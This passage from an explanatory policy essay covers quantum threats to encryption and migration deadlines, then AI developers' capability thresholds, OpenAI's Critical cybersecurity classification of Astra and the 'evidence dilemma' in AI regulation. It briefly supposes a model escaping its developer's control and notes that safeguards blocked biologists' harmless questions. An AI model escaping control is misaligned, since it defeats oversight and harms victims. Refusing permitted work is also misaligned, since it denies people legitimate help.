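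The inequality is less demanding for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a software update. An attacker needs a working machine to forge one, so for most signatures *x* is close to zero. But *y* can be large for cars, satellites and medical devices that are hard to update.

People disagree most about *z*. Quantum computers work with *qubits*, which make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable unit. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed much the same hardware, so nearly all of the improvement came from better methods. In early 2026, the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that it said would need fewer than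 100,000 qubits, though the design relies on long-distance connections between qubits, which engineers find harder to build.

Google also estimated in March 2026 that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break another common kind of encryption, based on elliptic curves, within minutes. It withheld the details because they might help attackers. Instead, it published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets outsiders confirm that someone has a method with the stated properties without learning how it works. The proof covers the calculation but not the assumptions about the hardware that would run it.

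By 2025, the largest general-purpose quantum computers announced by companies had only a little over 1,000 physical qubits. But the estimates matter because *z* can shrink without visible hardware progress. The estimates changed twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, and someone who watched only the number of qubits would have missed it.

In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, 32 experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at 19 to 34% on average, depending on how the authors interpreted their answers. Mosca, one of the authors, founded a company that helps organisations replace their encryption, so he has a stake in the answer. An organisation does not have to accept his figures. If *x* + *y* is 17 years, it only needs to decide whether it can tolerate the chance that someone builds the machine within 17 years.

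Several governments have set target dates:

- America's NIST proposed in 2024 to discourage the most common forms of the old encryption after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.
- Britain's NCSC advises organisations to have a plan by 2028, complete the most important replacements by 2031 and finish by 2035.
- The European Union's roadmap calls for replacing encryption in high-risk uses by the end of 2030.
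- Australia's cyber security agency advises organisations to stop using the old methods by the end of 2030.

These are target dates for finishing the work, but messages sent before then can remain at risk afterwards. If an organisation finishes in 2035 and some of the last messages it sent before finishing must stay secret for ten years, it is relying on nobody having the machine before 2045.

Companies that sell quantum computers have reasons to make *z* look small, and outsiders have disputed several of their claims. In February 2025, Microsoft announced a chip that it said used a new and more stable kind of qubit. The editors of *Nature*, which published the accompanying paper, attached a note saying that the results were not evidence for the physical states that such a qubit depends on. The physicist Henry Legg argued that Microsoft's test for those states was unreliable. Microsoft stood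 by its work and said it had more data. In 2021, researchers at a Microsoft-funded laboratory had retracted a *Nature* paper on the same states.

In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025), Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked another kind of claim, the supposed records for factoring numbers with quantum computers. RSA's security depends on factoring being hard, but they argued that the researchers had chosen numbers that were easy to factor by other means. Their criticism is a good reason not to measure progress by those records. It is weaker evidence that the danger is remote, because a quantum computer that could correct its own errors might advance quickly after years of unimpressive demonstrations. Nor would the criticism help an organisation whose secrets must last 25 years, which could safely delay only if a machine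 able to break RSA were more than 32 years away.

### How AI developers act on dangers they cannot exclude

Some AI companies have adopted triggers of their own. They define a dangerous ability in advance and promise certain safeguards if a model has it. Since tests can seldom rule out an ability, the companies also have to decide what to do when the results are unclear.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain such weapons. In one Anthropic trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established whether the model had crossed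 the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of this classification, OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before release.

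The next level in OpenAI's framework, "Critical", also requires safeguards while a model is under development. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model with that label. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing in stages a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

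In this case, the company acted more than three weeks before it reached a conclusion, and the conclusion supported the precaution. The 2025 decisions are harder to judge, because people would see no harm whether the safeguards prevented misuse or the model was never dangerous.

The companies spent staff time and computing power on these decisions, and they lost goodwill among biologists whose harmless questions the safeguards blocked. But they could still sell the products. A long pause in development would hurt them far more. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models adequately safe, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful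 developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

This argument has some force for dangers that grow with the industry as a whole. If five companies are about to build equally dangerous models, a pause by one of them removes at most a fifth of the danger, and perhaps less if its customers move to the others. The argument is weaker for harm that comes from one company's model. If Anthropic's model escaped its control, the harm to victims would be no smaller because a rival's model might have done the same. The new condition also lets the company judge for itself whether its lead is significant.

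Mengesha and colleagues write that developers' thresholds differ considerably and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They expect commercial pressure to outweigh voluntary restraint unless governments verify and enforce companies' promises. Anthropic's change of policy fits that expectation, but OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to halt some of its own work shows that companies sometimes accept costly restrictions. If a company can rewrite a trigger shortly before it would apply, the trigger is still useful for planning, but others cannot rely on the company to follow it.

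### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide whether to turn such promises into law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difficulty of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*: governments that act too early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. David Collingridge described a similar difficulty with technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand them, changing it has become slow and expensive.

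Supporters of early rules argue that some harms would be irreversible and that a regulator needs years to hire staff and learn its job. They also doubt that evidence will emerge on its own, because companies hold most of it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare demands for more proof to the tobacco industry's tactics, and warn that a very high standard of evidence can become an excuse for inaction. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents.

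Those who prefer to wait point out that an early rule may regulate the wrong thing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Xavier notes that much recent progress has come from further training after the main training stage and from giving models more computing time to answer. Rules that depend only on the scale of training may therefore miss some capable models, though the European Commission can reduce this risk by changing the threshold. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), add that drastic restrictions on who can build powerful AI could concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences that help however AI develops.

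The two sides disagree partly about what people will learn and when. Xavier describes OECD scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI progress by 2030 to rapid acceleration, and reports that present evidence cannot exclude any of them. Waiting a year would be sensible if it would show which scenario was right and little could go wrong in the meantime, but not if the evidence is likely to come from a disaster or remain in company files.

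Option value is a reason to treat rules differently according to how easily legislators can undo them. A two-year duty to report serious incidents resembles a pilot, because it costs fairly little, produces information and ends unless legislators renew it. A permanent licensing system is harder to reverse, because the officials who run it and the companies that hold licences will have reasons to defend it. Companies can also take irreversible steps. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer cannot undo the release if evidence of danger emerges later.

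Xavier proposes writing triggers into the rules, so that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension begin automatically when certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear. This lets people who disagree about how likely a danger is agree now on how to respond if signs of it appear. But the triggers work only if companies report incidents and testers have enough access to detect the abilities. A government that is not ready to restrict AI may therefore still have good reason to require reporting and access early.
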